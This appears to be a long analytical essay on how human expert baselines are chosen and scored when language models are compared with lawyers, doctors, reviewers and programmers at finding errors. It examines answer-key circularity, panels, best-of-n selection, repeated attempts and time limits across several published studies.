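The senior lawyers have no F-score because the answer key is their own majority view. If we marked that view against itself, it would score 100%, and no model could beat it. A model that disagreed with the seniors would lose marks even when it was right.

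We can work out how large this effect is for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the expert who writes the key is right with probability e, a model is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. The model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is

measured score = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

Suppose a model's yes-or-no judgments are scored against an expert's. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model will score 86%. Even a perfect model would score only 90%, while the expert would score 100% despite being less accurate than either model. A junior lawyer who had learned the expert's habits, including the bad ones, could also outscore a more accurate model.

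A majority vote makes mistakes in the key less likely but doesn't solve this problem. The senior lawyers also agreed with one another less than the junior lawyers did, so their majority view sometimes settled real disagreements. The researchers could have measured the seniors as reviewers by scoring each one against the majority of the others. The study compares models only with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, so it doesn't show whether models are better or worse than senior lawyers. The paper's claim that "the era of LLM dominance in legal contract review is upon us" therefore goes beyond the groups the researchers tested.

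### Invoice review, with a separate panel

Onit's next study used different people to set the answer key and to provide the baseline. In *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), nine experienced invoice reviewers decided which charges on 50 legal invoices broke the client's billing rules. Eleven other people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 then reviewed some of the invoices.

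| Reviewer | F-score for whole invoices | F-score for single charges | Seconds per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced lawyers | 0.72 | 0.43 | 195 |
| Early-career lawyers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 258 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 0.68 | 0.37 | 317 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 0.82 | 0.52 | 21 for whole invoices, 6 for single charges |
| Highest-scoring model | 0.92 | 0.81 | 9 |

More experienced lawyers did slightly better, which narrowed the models' lead, but every model beat all three groups.

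The panel that set the key included people with much the same background as the experienced reviewers, so the result doesn't show that experienced lawyers find fewer than half of the improper charges that experts can find. The panel's members mostly agreed on which charges to dispute but often disagreed on the reason. Combining a panel's answers also removes many individual slips, whereas each person in the baseline worked alone, in one pass without revisions. The researchers, meanwhile, refined the models' prompts through repeated testing.

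The human reviewers also had less information than they would at work, since they couldn't see the history of the case or the client's dealings with the law firm. Whitehouse and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the low human scores. They also asked the reviewers which invoices they would dispute in practice, given factors such as the client relationship. Agreement with the panel was 72% under the strict rules and 78% with this discretion. This 6-point difference is larger than the gap between the experienced lawyers and the non-lawyers on whole invoices.

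### Two doctors with different strengths

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues concluded in *MEDEC* (2025, first released in December 2024) that doctors still outperformed the models they tested at finding and correcting errors in clinical texts. They collected 3,848 texts, some from medical exam questions and others from real hospital notes. Each text was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug.

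"Doctors" here means two people. Together they reviewed 569 of the 925 test notes, including 242 that both reviewed. On the shared notes, they agreed 69% of the time on whether there was an error and 58% on which sentence was faulty, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025). This later study tested newer models on the same benchmark and gave each model ten solved examples that resembled the note under review, but the doctors had no such examples.

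Ahmed and colleagues report the 21% for GPT-4.1 in the last column below. We can calculate the other figures in the last two columns from the published accuracy and the detection rates for each type of error. For the doctors, this assumes their notes had the same mix of errors as the whole test set.

| Critic | Note correctly judged right or wrong | Faulty sentence correctly identified | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes wrongly flagged |
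|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | about 71% | about 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 70.2% | 65.6% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 67.5% | 61.4% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with examples (2025) | 72.9% | 70.4% | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5 with examples (2025) | 74.1% | 69.8% | 95% | 48% |

Doctor 1 was clearly better than the 2024 models at judging whether a note contained an error, but Doctor 2 was only 1.4 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The doctors reviewed an average of about 400 notes each, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so Doctor 2's lead could easily be chance. If the researchers had hired only Doctor 2, they would have had little basis for saying that doctors outperform models at detecting errors.

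The newer models fall between the two doctors on this measure and are ahead of both at identifying the faulty sentence. Doctor 1 still had an advantage, as the last two columns show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 raised false alarms about as often as Doctor 1 but flagged far fewer of the flawed notes. GPT-5 flagged more of the flawed notes than either doctor but also wrongly flagged almost half of the correct ones. If a study had reported only detection rates, o1-preview would have appeared well ahead of both doctors, although it wrongly flagged 62% of the correct notes.

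Which doctor did better also depended on the source of the notes. On exam-based texts, Doctor 1 identified the sentence with the error (or correctly reported that there was no error) 77% of the time and Doctor 2 did so 65% of the time. On real hospital notes, Doctor 1 scored 42% and Doctor 2 scored 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70% on the hospital notes, 28 points above Doctor 1 and one point below Doctor 2.

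Corrections differed even more. On a scale of how closely a correction's wording resembles the reference answer, Doctor 2 scored 0.71, o1-preview 0.70 and Doctor 1 only 0.45. Some of that gap reflects style. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections, and that the scoring handles synonyms poorly. In one case the reference answer was "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", and Doctor 2 and several models gave another name for the same disease. The best correction score in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues was 0.69, slightly below Doctor 2's.

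This benchmark avoids the circularity of the contract study because the researchers planted the errors, with medical students inserting those in the hospital notes. The answer key can still contain mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee the doctors a perfect score.

### How FindTheFlaws built its expert baselines

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of long answers with expert notes on their errors. Models from 2024 and early 2025 had to decide whether an answer, or a sentence in it, was correct, and to name the error if it wasn't. A Claude model then judged whether the named error matched the expert's note.

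The experts who provided the baselines varied considerably. The table shows human accuracy and the best model's accuracy on each task.

| Material | Source of the human baseline | Judging correct or flawed: people / best model | Naming the error: people / best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | One clinician per question | 58% / 84% | 34% / 66% |
| Arguments about surgery | Majority vote of three clinicians | 91% / 91% | 85% / 82% |
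| Arguments about law | One legal expert per sentence | 90% / 89% | 59% / 82% |
| Arguments about Lojban, a constructed language | One expert in the language | 92% / 84% | 87% / 72% |
| Python programs | One programmer, marked against another | 98% / 97% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether the programs work | One programmer, usually marked against another | 92% / 90% | 60% / 61% |

Models clearly beat the clinicians on the exam questions but clearly lost to the Lojban expert. On most of the other tasks, the best model and the people were close. The people reviewed only the first 20 arguments about surgery and Lojban, while the models reviewed all of them.

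Recchia and colleagues call their estimates of expert performance "conservative", meaning that experts could probably do better. For the Python baseline, they had no third programmer to test, so they treated one annotator's answers as correct and marked the other against them. The second annotator could therefore lose marks for correct answers when the first had made a mistake, which is why they describe the result as a lower bound. For the exam questions, they add that several clinicians together might have scored higher than one.

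The statement that models performed at or above "conservative estimates of human expert performance" on most of the datasets does not show that they match the best that experts can do. A model that falls short of such an estimate, as on Lojban, is very likely behind experts.

Some features of the material raise the human score instead. For surgery, law and Lojban, the researchers left out sentences on which their original experts had disagreed. In a sample of 204 sentences about surgery, the two original reviewers agreed on 82%. Three new clinicians, voting together, matched them on 91% of the remaining sentences. Leaving out the disputed sentences makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which experts are likely to differ.

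The researchers chose the exam questions so that an earlier GPT-4 model would get 80% wrong, and used that model's answers as the ones to be checked. The questions came from American exams, while most of the clinicians who annotated them trained or worked in Britain. The researchers dropped 97 of 319 questions because neither of the two annotating clinicians had reached the official answer, and the two still agreed with each other on only 52% of the rest. The clinicians' low baseline of 58% may partly reflect differences between American and British medical practice, as well as errors in the answer key.

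The lawyer's result for naming errors also needs careful interpretation. The lawyer could tell correct sentences from flawed ones about as well as the best model, yet named the same error as the reference only 59% of the time. The two Claude models scored 80% and 82%, while a GPT model and an o-series model from OpenAI scored 54% and 46%. A Claude model did the grading and may have given higher scores to explanations in a familiar style. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their grader could favour certain styles, but the results don't show whether it did.

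Two sets of science and mathematics problems had no human baseline for naming errors, so the researchers used what they call an "analogue". They showed a language model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked where the flawed one first went wrong. Its answers matched the experts' notes 93% of the time on one set and 74% on the other. Models that saw only the flawed solution reached at most 75% on the first set and 65% on the second.

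The analogue estimates how often a well-informed reader would disagree about the location of the first error. The researchers say it "gets to 'cheat'" by seeing the correct solution. Neither the 93% nor the 74% measures how well an expert would do on the actual task, and the gap to the other models doesn't show that humans do better.

### Do credentials predict who finds the flaws?

The Wenzhou results show a large benefit from knowing the field. Radiologists found twice as many errors as non-physicians and raised almost no false alarms. There is much less evidence that rank within a field matters. Junior radiologists in Wenzhou did about as well as senior ones, and in the contract study the cheaper outsourced reviewers did slightly better than the junior lawyers, though they took more than three times as long.

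The senior radiologists' advantage in Cologne comes mainly from one person. The better senior found 94.7% of the errors, and the two seniors averaged 89.3%, so the other found about 84%, only slightly more than GPT-4 or the average resident. The two seniors differed by about 11 points, more than the 9-point gap between the seniors' average and everyone else's.

The doctors who helped build *FindTheFlaws* provide another small test of whether credentials matter, though for answering exam questions rather than finding errors. One pool consisted of seven licensed British doctors, a doctor who hadn't yet completed registration, and a surgical resident from abroad. Their agreement with the official answers ranged from 51% to 59%, and the unregistered doctor and the resident tied for second at 57%. Most of the nine answered only 34 to 70 questions, so the differences could all be due to chance,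 but there is no sign that a full licence helped.

A warning had a larger effect on one clinician. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. A medical resident who worked on the entire set then agreed with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%, while the agreement rate for the pool of nine barely changed. The later questions may have been easier, so we can't be sure the warning caused the resident's improvement, but changing the instructions may be an alternative to hiring people with better credentials.

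Small groups make it hard to detect any real effect of rank. The invoice study had three or four people in each group, and each person reviewed about 21 invoices, so chance could easily produce the 4.5-point gap between the experienced lawyers and the non-lawyers. The Cologne study included enough errors to measure each reader fairly well, but it had only two readers of each rank.

If radiologists of the same rank typically differ by about as much as the two seniors did, their scores have a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. With two people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages would then have a standard error of about 8 points, however many reports they read. With 20 people in each group, it would fall to about 2.5 points. A study to find out whether seniors detect more errors than residents would therefore need more radiologists, and adding more errors to the reports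 wouldn't make up for having too few.

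## Should the model be compared with the average reviewer, the best one or a panel?

A study with several human critics needs a single human score. The researcher can average the critics' scores, take the best one or merge everyone's findings into one list. Each method produces a different baseline from the same critiques. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* therefore recommends stating how the human score was computed, for example as an average of individual scores or by majority vote.

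The peer-review study by Kim and colleagues is a good test of how much the choice of human reviewer matters, because most of its 82 papers had about three human reviewers. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms. The table compares GPT-5.2 and two other models from late 2025 with the human reviewers whom the scientists rated best and worst on each paper. A "good" criticism is correct, significant and well supported.

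| Measure | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct criticisms | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Good criticisms | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Number of good criticisms | 544 | 244 | 259 | 260 | 236 |
| AI review at least as good as top-rated human's | – | – | 48.6% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| AI review at least as good as lowest-rated human's | – | – | 73.4% | 68.8% | 59.6% |

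All three models were correct less often than the top-rated humans, and only GPT-5.2 clearly beat them on the share of good criticisms. All three beat the lowest-rated humans on that share.

The comparison leaves out the middle reviewer, but we can estimate an average from another part of the study, which covers the 53 papers with three human reviews. About 43% of all the human criticisms of those papers were good, so GPT-5.2 is ahead of the average reviewer too.

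The same scientists put GPT-5.2 well ahead of the top-rated human reviewer when they graded criticisms one at a time, but no better than level when they judged whole reviews. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases (95% interval 39% to 59%) and worse in the rest. In about a quarter of cases, they considered it worse than even the lowest-rated human's review.

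### Short reviews and the share of good criticisms

Length probably explains part of this discrepancy. Kim and colleagues allowed each model at most five criticisms per paper, and the models averaged 4.2. Human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms, with one running to 72. Kim and colleagues also told the models to raise only significant issues, and to write nothing if they found none. Journal reviewers had no such instruction, and often point out typos and ask for small clarifications. The grading scale classed typos as marginally significant, so a criticism about a typo could never count as good.

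Scoring reviews by the share of their criticisms that are good favours short, selective reviews. Suppose a reviewer lists ten criticisms in order of importance, and four of the first five are good but only one of the last five is. The share is 50%. If the reviewer deletes the last five, the share rises to 80%, although the review now contains one fewer good criticism.

The researchers instead call the five-criticism limit "a stricter bar for AI" and argue that averaging within each paper first removes the asymmetry. They are right about the limit if the measure is the number of good criticisms. The table counts a criticism twice if two scientists graded it, but after dividing by the number of gradings, the top-rated humans make about 5.0 good criticisms per review and GPT-5.2 makes 2.4. A model limited to five criticisms would need almost all of them to be good to match the top-rated humans.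 By this measure, GPT-5.2 is roughly level with the lowest-rated human.

The argument is weaker for the share of good criticisms. Averaging by paper stops the 72-item review from outweighing the others, but that review's share still includes every minor point in it.

Some evidence suggests that the limit itself matters less than the instruction to be selective. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4, it wrote about twice as many criticisms (7.4 per paper instead of 3.6). The share of good ones stayed about the same (95% compared with 94%), and the model raised 42% of the good human criticisms instead of 27%. An AI grader made these judgments, so we can't compare the percentages directly with the scientists' grades. But they suggest that GPT-5.2 might have written more without much loss of quality. Researchers could make the comparison more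 even by also asking the human reviewers for their five most important criticisms, or by letting the models write as much as they like and counting good criticisms on both sides.

### Choosing the best reviewer afterwards

Best-of-n selection means taking the best of n performances after seeing how they turned out. The winner is usually skilled, but also usually lucky, and the luck won't carry over to the next test. If n people are equally skilled and their scores vary by chance in a roughly bell-shaped way, then

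expected best score ≈ average score + c × standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures the chance variation in one person's score, and c is about 0.56 for two people, 0.85 for three and 1.27 for six.

Suppose three equally skilled reviewers each have a 50% chance of finding any given flaw in a set of 20. The standard deviation of each reviewer's score is about 11 points, so the best of the three will score about 59% on average. That reviewer's expected score on the next 20 flaws is still 50%. A model that reliably finds 55% would typically lose to the "best human" on the first set, but it would be the better choice for the next one.

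Larger tests reduce this problem. In the Cologne study of radiology reports, six radiologists found an average of 83% of 150 errors, and the best found 94.7%. With that many errors, the standard deviation of a radiologist's score due to chance is only about 3 points, so luck alone would put the best of six equally skilled radiologists at around 87%. Most of the best radiologist's lead was therefore probably due to skill.

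Kim and colleagues had much less evidence about each reviewer, because the scientists chose the top-rated human separately for every paper, based on one review. "Top-rated human" means whoever did best on that paper, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether that reviewer would do as well on another one.

If a review contains eight criticisms and each has a 42% chance of being good (midway between the two human scores), the share of good criticisms will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the scientists had simply picked the reviews with the highest and lowest shares, the best of three equally skilled reviewers would average about 57% and the worst about 27%. The actual scores were 48.2% and 36.2%, a gap of only 12 points, so the scientists evidently chose on other grounds, perhaps breadth or one especially important point.

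The top-rated human often did not have the highest share of good criticisms. A baseline that used the highest human share on each paper would probably come close to GPT-5.2's 60%, or exceed it if the reviewers also differed in skill. I don't think that baseline would be fairer, because it gives people three chances per paper and the model one.

The scientists' opinions also affect both the grades and the choice of top reviewer. For the 27 papers that two scientists graded, the researchers could let one scientist choose the top reviewer and use only the other's grades. The same person's opinions would then no longer affect both, though the top reviewer might still have been lucky on that paper. The grading sheet also labelled the AI reviews as AI, so the scientists' attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered the scores.

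The model was selected too, because the headline result comes from the best of three. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated humans has a p-value of 0.009. Multiplying by three to allow for the three models gives 0.027, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-5.2 was also the best over the whole set of papers, and choosing a model that way leaves less room for luck than choosing paper by paper.

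Benchmarks outside peer review differ on whether to use the best performer as the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, uses the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of game-like puzzles, ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they took and uses someone near the middle, so that one exceptional run can't set the standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes reporting where a model falls in the whole distribution of human performance, which avoids choosing a single person.

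### What a panel finds

A journal editor rarely relies on one reviewer. A pooled panel misses a flaw only when every member misses it. For members who find a flaw with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, independently of one another,

panel detection rate = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms together. Three reviewers who each find 40% of the flaws miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% between them, so the panel finds 78.4%. A model that finds 60% beats each of the three reviewers by 20 points and loses to the panel by 18.

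The formula assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, but some flaws are hard for everyone. The table keeps each reviewer's overall rate at 40% but varies how that rate is spread across the flaws.

| Invented set of flaws | Each reviewer finds | Panel of three finds | Model at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 40% | 78.4% | Loses by 18 points |
| Half found 70% of the time, half 10% | 40% | 62.2% | Loses by 2 points |
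| Half found 80% of the time, half never | 40% | 49.6% | Wins by 10 points |

The individual scores are identical in all three rows, so readers can't tell from those scores alone whether the panel would beat the model. To find out, researchers have to merge the reviewers' lists of findings. The panel can do better than the formula predicts if its members specialise, for example if one checks the statistics and another the chemistry.

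Merging the reviewers' lists also keeps every reviewer's false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound programs by mistake, a panel of three flags about 27% of them.

### How much reviewers overlap

Kim and colleagues measured overlap by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A language model then judged whether the two criticisms in each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 21% of pairs from two different AI models.

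The 3% is the share of all pairs of criticisms that match, which is lower than the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also makes. Two reviews of nine criticisms each form 81 pairs. If they have two criticisms in common, only 2.5% of the pairs match, although more than a fifth of each review's criticisms appear in the other. Among the human reviewers, 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review.

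Review length also exaggerates the contrast with the models. AI reviews were about half as long as human ones, so the same proportion of shared criticisms would produce about twice the percentage of matching pairs, or roughly 6%. The rest of the gap, from 6% to 21%, probably reflects real agreement between the models. The identical prompts may have contributed to that agreement, since they told every model to apply the same criteria in the same order of priority. The human figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0% to 7.7%, and the researchers checked the language model's matching on a set that contained no pairs of human criticisms.

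We can use the 25.8% to estimate roughly what share of the available issues a human panel would find. If two reviewers choose issues independently, the fraction of the first reviewer's issues that the second also raises is an estimate of the fraction of all available issues that the second finds. If each reviewer finds 26%, a panel of three would find about 59%. The true rate per reviewer is probably lower, because issues that one reviewer has raised tend to be easier than average for another to find. Still, 26% is close to the results of controlled trials. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in these trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts.

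Shared blind spots are easier to measure among models, because researchers can run many models on the same inserted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran six models in the same reviewing software on papers with inserted errors. Each model caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have caught about 99%, but they caught 83.3%. Some of the shortfall may come from faults in the test itself. The researchers checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

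*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar pattern with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed. One was a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. Adding more models of the same kind might not help with such errors. A human reviewer who routinely asks about unreported measures could add more to the panel than another model with a higher overall score, although Litvak didn't test any people.

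Kim and colleagues also simulated panels by combining the reviews they had already collected for the 53 papers that had three human reviews. We can calculate the middle column from their figures.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Good criticisms, including repeats | Good criticisms that no other panel member raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
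| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with a model left the figure in the last column unchanged and gave authors fewer criticisms to read. Replacing all three humans cut that figure by more than half. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can add to a human panel but shouldn't replace it. GPT-5.2's lead over individual reviewers is consistent with this, because three strong reviewers who repeat one another can be less useful as a panel than three weaker ones who don't.

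However, the last column exaggerates the weakness of the all-AI panel. If all three models find a paper's most serious flaw, the column omits it because no model raised it alone, even though the authors would still learn about it. Counting each distinct good criticism once would better measure what the authors receive. The limit of five criticisms per model also restricts how many an all-AI panel can contribute.

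### How many attempts does the model get?

The comparison also depends on how many times the model reviews the same work. A researcher may report a typical attempt, the best attempt or everything found across all attempts. McCaslin and colleagues ask AI developers to report how many times they ran a test, along with representative statistics such as the mean or maximum. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 scientific papers, gives separate scores for one attempt and for four. The four-attempt score is more comparable to a panel's score than to one person's.

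Repeated attempts by one model are usually less independent than reviews by different people. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI auditor read short programs up to eight times. The faulty programs had all passed their visible tests, so their bugs were fairly subtle. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs, and at least one of eight readings flagged 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. In a separate test on scientific code, going from one reading to eight raised the share of faulty programs flagged from 61.7% to 72.8% and the share of correct programs flagged from 19.8% to 36.0%. Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors.

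In OpenAI's 2024 comparison, CriticGPT chose each critique from 28 candidates, while a contractor submitted the only one they wrote. The software built the candidates in four stages. At each stage it made the model begin a new comment, sampled four continuations of each draft and kept the two that the reward model scored highest.

The software chose a critique before any grader saw it, rather than picking the best one after grading. It can do the same for the next program, so CriticGPT's score is a fair estimate of how the whole system would perform again. The score is a weaker guide to what the model writes in a single attempt. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, partly because it was more cautious. But the search can't explain the models' whole lead over the contractors, because ordinary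 ChatGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

The researchers could have given people a similar advantage by collecting several contractors' critiques of each program and letting the reward model choose one. That would compare two systems for producing a critique. To compare individual critics instead, they could have judged CriticGPT's single attempts against single human critiques.

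For someone deciding how to spend a review budget, it can be fairer to give the model and the person as many attempts as the same money buys than to give them equal numbers. 28 attempts by a model may cost less than one by a person. But a result obtained this way can't support the claim that a single attempt by the model is better than a single attempt by a person.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent can build other agents, compares the agent's average score over three successful builds with each of two human attempts. The agent scores below the better human attempt on most tasks, but at or below both attempts on only three. Leaving out failed builds probably inflates the agent's score, while using the better of two people inflates the human score. The benchmark reports both human scores, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice between them.

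## How does the time allowed change what people find?

The contractors in OpenAI's 2024 study took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. The time people spend can differ from both the time limit and the time an employer pays for, and many people stop well before the limit. In OpenAI's 2022 study, the contractors who searched summaries for flaws had no time limit, yet they missed about three in four of the planted flaws.

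People can work for longer than they are paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, found that 66% reported spending at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Journal reviewers usually work unpaid, with a deadline but no limit on their hours. In a survey cited in Moher's *How to peer review a manuscript* (2025), reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health* reported spending about 2.4 hours on a review. A study that gave these reviewers 30 minutes per paper wouldn't measure ordinary peer review.

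### Flaws found against minutes spent

People usually find the easy flaws early, so the number they find rises quickly and then levels off. A simple formula for this is

h(t) = c × (1 − 2^(−t/T))

where t is the time spent, c is the number of flaws the person would find with unlimited time, and T is the time it takes to find half of those.

Suppose two groups review programs with 100 known flaws. The fast starters have c = 50 and T = 15 minutes, and the slow starters have c = 90 and T = 50 minutes. A model finds 60 of the flaws.

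| Minutes spent (invented example) | Fast starters | Slow starters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 68 | 60 |
| 200 | 50 | 84 | 60 |

If a study stopped everyone at 50 minutes, both groups would have the same score, 15 flaws behind the model. With more time, only the slow starters would ever overtake the model, after about 79 minutes. At 50 minutes they are still finding flaws faster, and would find about six more in the next ten minutes, compared with about two for the fast starters.

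Researchers can estimate that slope with little extra effort by recording when each critic writes each comment. More time could reverse the result if people are still finding flaws at a steady rate when time runs out, but it probably won't if they found nothing in the last 20 minutes. The 2024 study reports only a median time, so we can't draw the contractors' curve. But McAleese and colleagues write that contractors made fewer comments "despite" the 50 minutes, which suggests that the researchers didn't think lack of time was the main problem.

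The formula leaves out reading time. The curve starts flat for a person who must read a 30-page report before noticing anything, while a model reads the report in seconds. Short time limits therefore hurt people most on long material. The formula also leaves out false alarms. People may use extra time to check their comments and delete the wrong ones, or to add doubtful ones.

### Slower reviews in software inspection

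*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who reviewed their own work and logged their time and defects under a method called the Personal Software Process. Review speed was related to the share of defects removed, even after controlling for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

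This is good evidence that speed matters, but the researchers didn't assign each developer a speed. Developers who find many defects may also slow down to record them, so finding more defects could explain some of the extra time. Going slowly also has limits, since careful reviewers still missed a large share of the defects in their code.

By this standard, the 2024 contractors weren't rushed. A 40-line program takes 12 minutes at 200 lines an hour, and they spent about four times that long on programs of roughly this size. But they were reading unfamiliar code and had to write up what they found, so they needed more time than a developer checking their own program.

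Another code review study, which Conley summarises in a blog post, found that effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour of reviewing. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were above average at finding defects. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found a below-average number of defects per line in 87% of cases. Defects per line is a weaker measure than a detection rate, because a reviewer who reads clean code quickly will also find few defects. If the drop after an hour is real, one four-hour session may be less effective than four one-hour sessions, and readers can't tell which was used if a study reports only total minutes.

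Training can also help people find more in the same time. In a randomised trial that the *BMJ* published in 2004, journal reviewers who received training found significantly more major errors than a control group but took no longer over their reviews. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. Two human baselines that both allow two hours per paper can therefore be quite different if only one uses recently trained reviewers.

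### Ten-minute reviews

Experiments often use much shorter sessions than these. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. To cover a whole file in that time, they had to review at least 460 lines an hour, more than twice the rate Kemerer and Paulk recommend.

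The limit also affected the choice of code. The researchers shortened the files and removed their dependencies on other files so that people could review them in ten minutes. This suited their study of how people look at code labelled as AI-generated. In a comparison between people and a model, the same editing would remove every flaw that depends on how several files interact, so a short limit would change the kind of flaw tested as well as the people's score.

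Khojah and colleagues found that people looked longer at code with the AI label, up to 60% longer for the more complex code, although their eyes moved across it in much the same way. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Telling human critics that a model wrote the program could therefore increase the time they spend, and perhaps their score, even if the time limit stays the same.

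### Twenty minutes to pick the correct program

In an appendix to the 2024 OpenAI paper, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment with a stricter time limit. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the usual pool had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some saw model-written critiques of both solutions.

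The critiques did not significantly help the contractors, whose accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. This is unsurprising, since a wrong solution to a competition problem may fail on only a few unusual inputs. Running both programs on those inputs could have exposed the error.

The short limit and the ban on running code may well explain why contractors did badly on the hardest pairs, but they don't easily explain why the critiques failed to help. Contractors without critiques faced the same restrictions, and a person short of time should benefit more from a correct hint. Contractors may have seen useful hints and had no time or means to confirm them, but McAleese and colleagues say that the critics couldn't spot the bugs. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computation. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get even one correct solution to such hard problems, but they sampled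 only one critique of each solution, from an early critic without the later search procedure.

So the experiment doesn't show that people need more than 20 minutes, or that critiques are useless to people in a hurry. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some contractors an hour and let others run the code, all with the same pairs and critiques.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) suggest that time limits and fatigue may have lowered their human annotators' accuracy. This is plausible, but they don't report how long the annotators took. The researchers planted one to three factual errors in one of two long answers and asked three non-expert annotators which answer was better. When the annotators chose a side, they picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time, while a GPT-4o system that could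 search the web did so 81% of the time. With only 100 pairs of answers, the four-point gap could also be due to chance.

### When people overtook the model after a day

The clearest cases of results reversing with time come from research engineering, where the task is to build something rather than criticise it. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked AI agents and people to replicate machine-learning papers without the original code. Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, made three attempts at each of four papers. The model was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024.

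o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people's scores rose slowly at the start, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. They overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with longer human attempts, the people reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues note that this matches the pattern in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research engineering tasks by Wijk and colleagues, where agents also led early and then fell behind.

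The human curve shows how strong performers did. The researchers matched people to the papers they felt most confident about, used the best of the three attempts as the expert score, and after a week let only the best attempt continue. An average participant would probably have overtaken o1 later, if at all. People worked part-time over four weeks, and their total hours include time when their computers ran experiments unattended, so an overnight run could add ten hours to someone's total.

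The agents in this comparison are now dated. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a newer system, AiScientist, scored above 60% on two of the benchmark's papers but only about 10% on another, with 24 hours per paper. These scores can't be compared with the PhDs' 41.4%, because that figure is an average over three specific papers and scores vary greatly between papers. Researchers would have to run both people and the best agents on the same papers again to find out whether people still overtake them.

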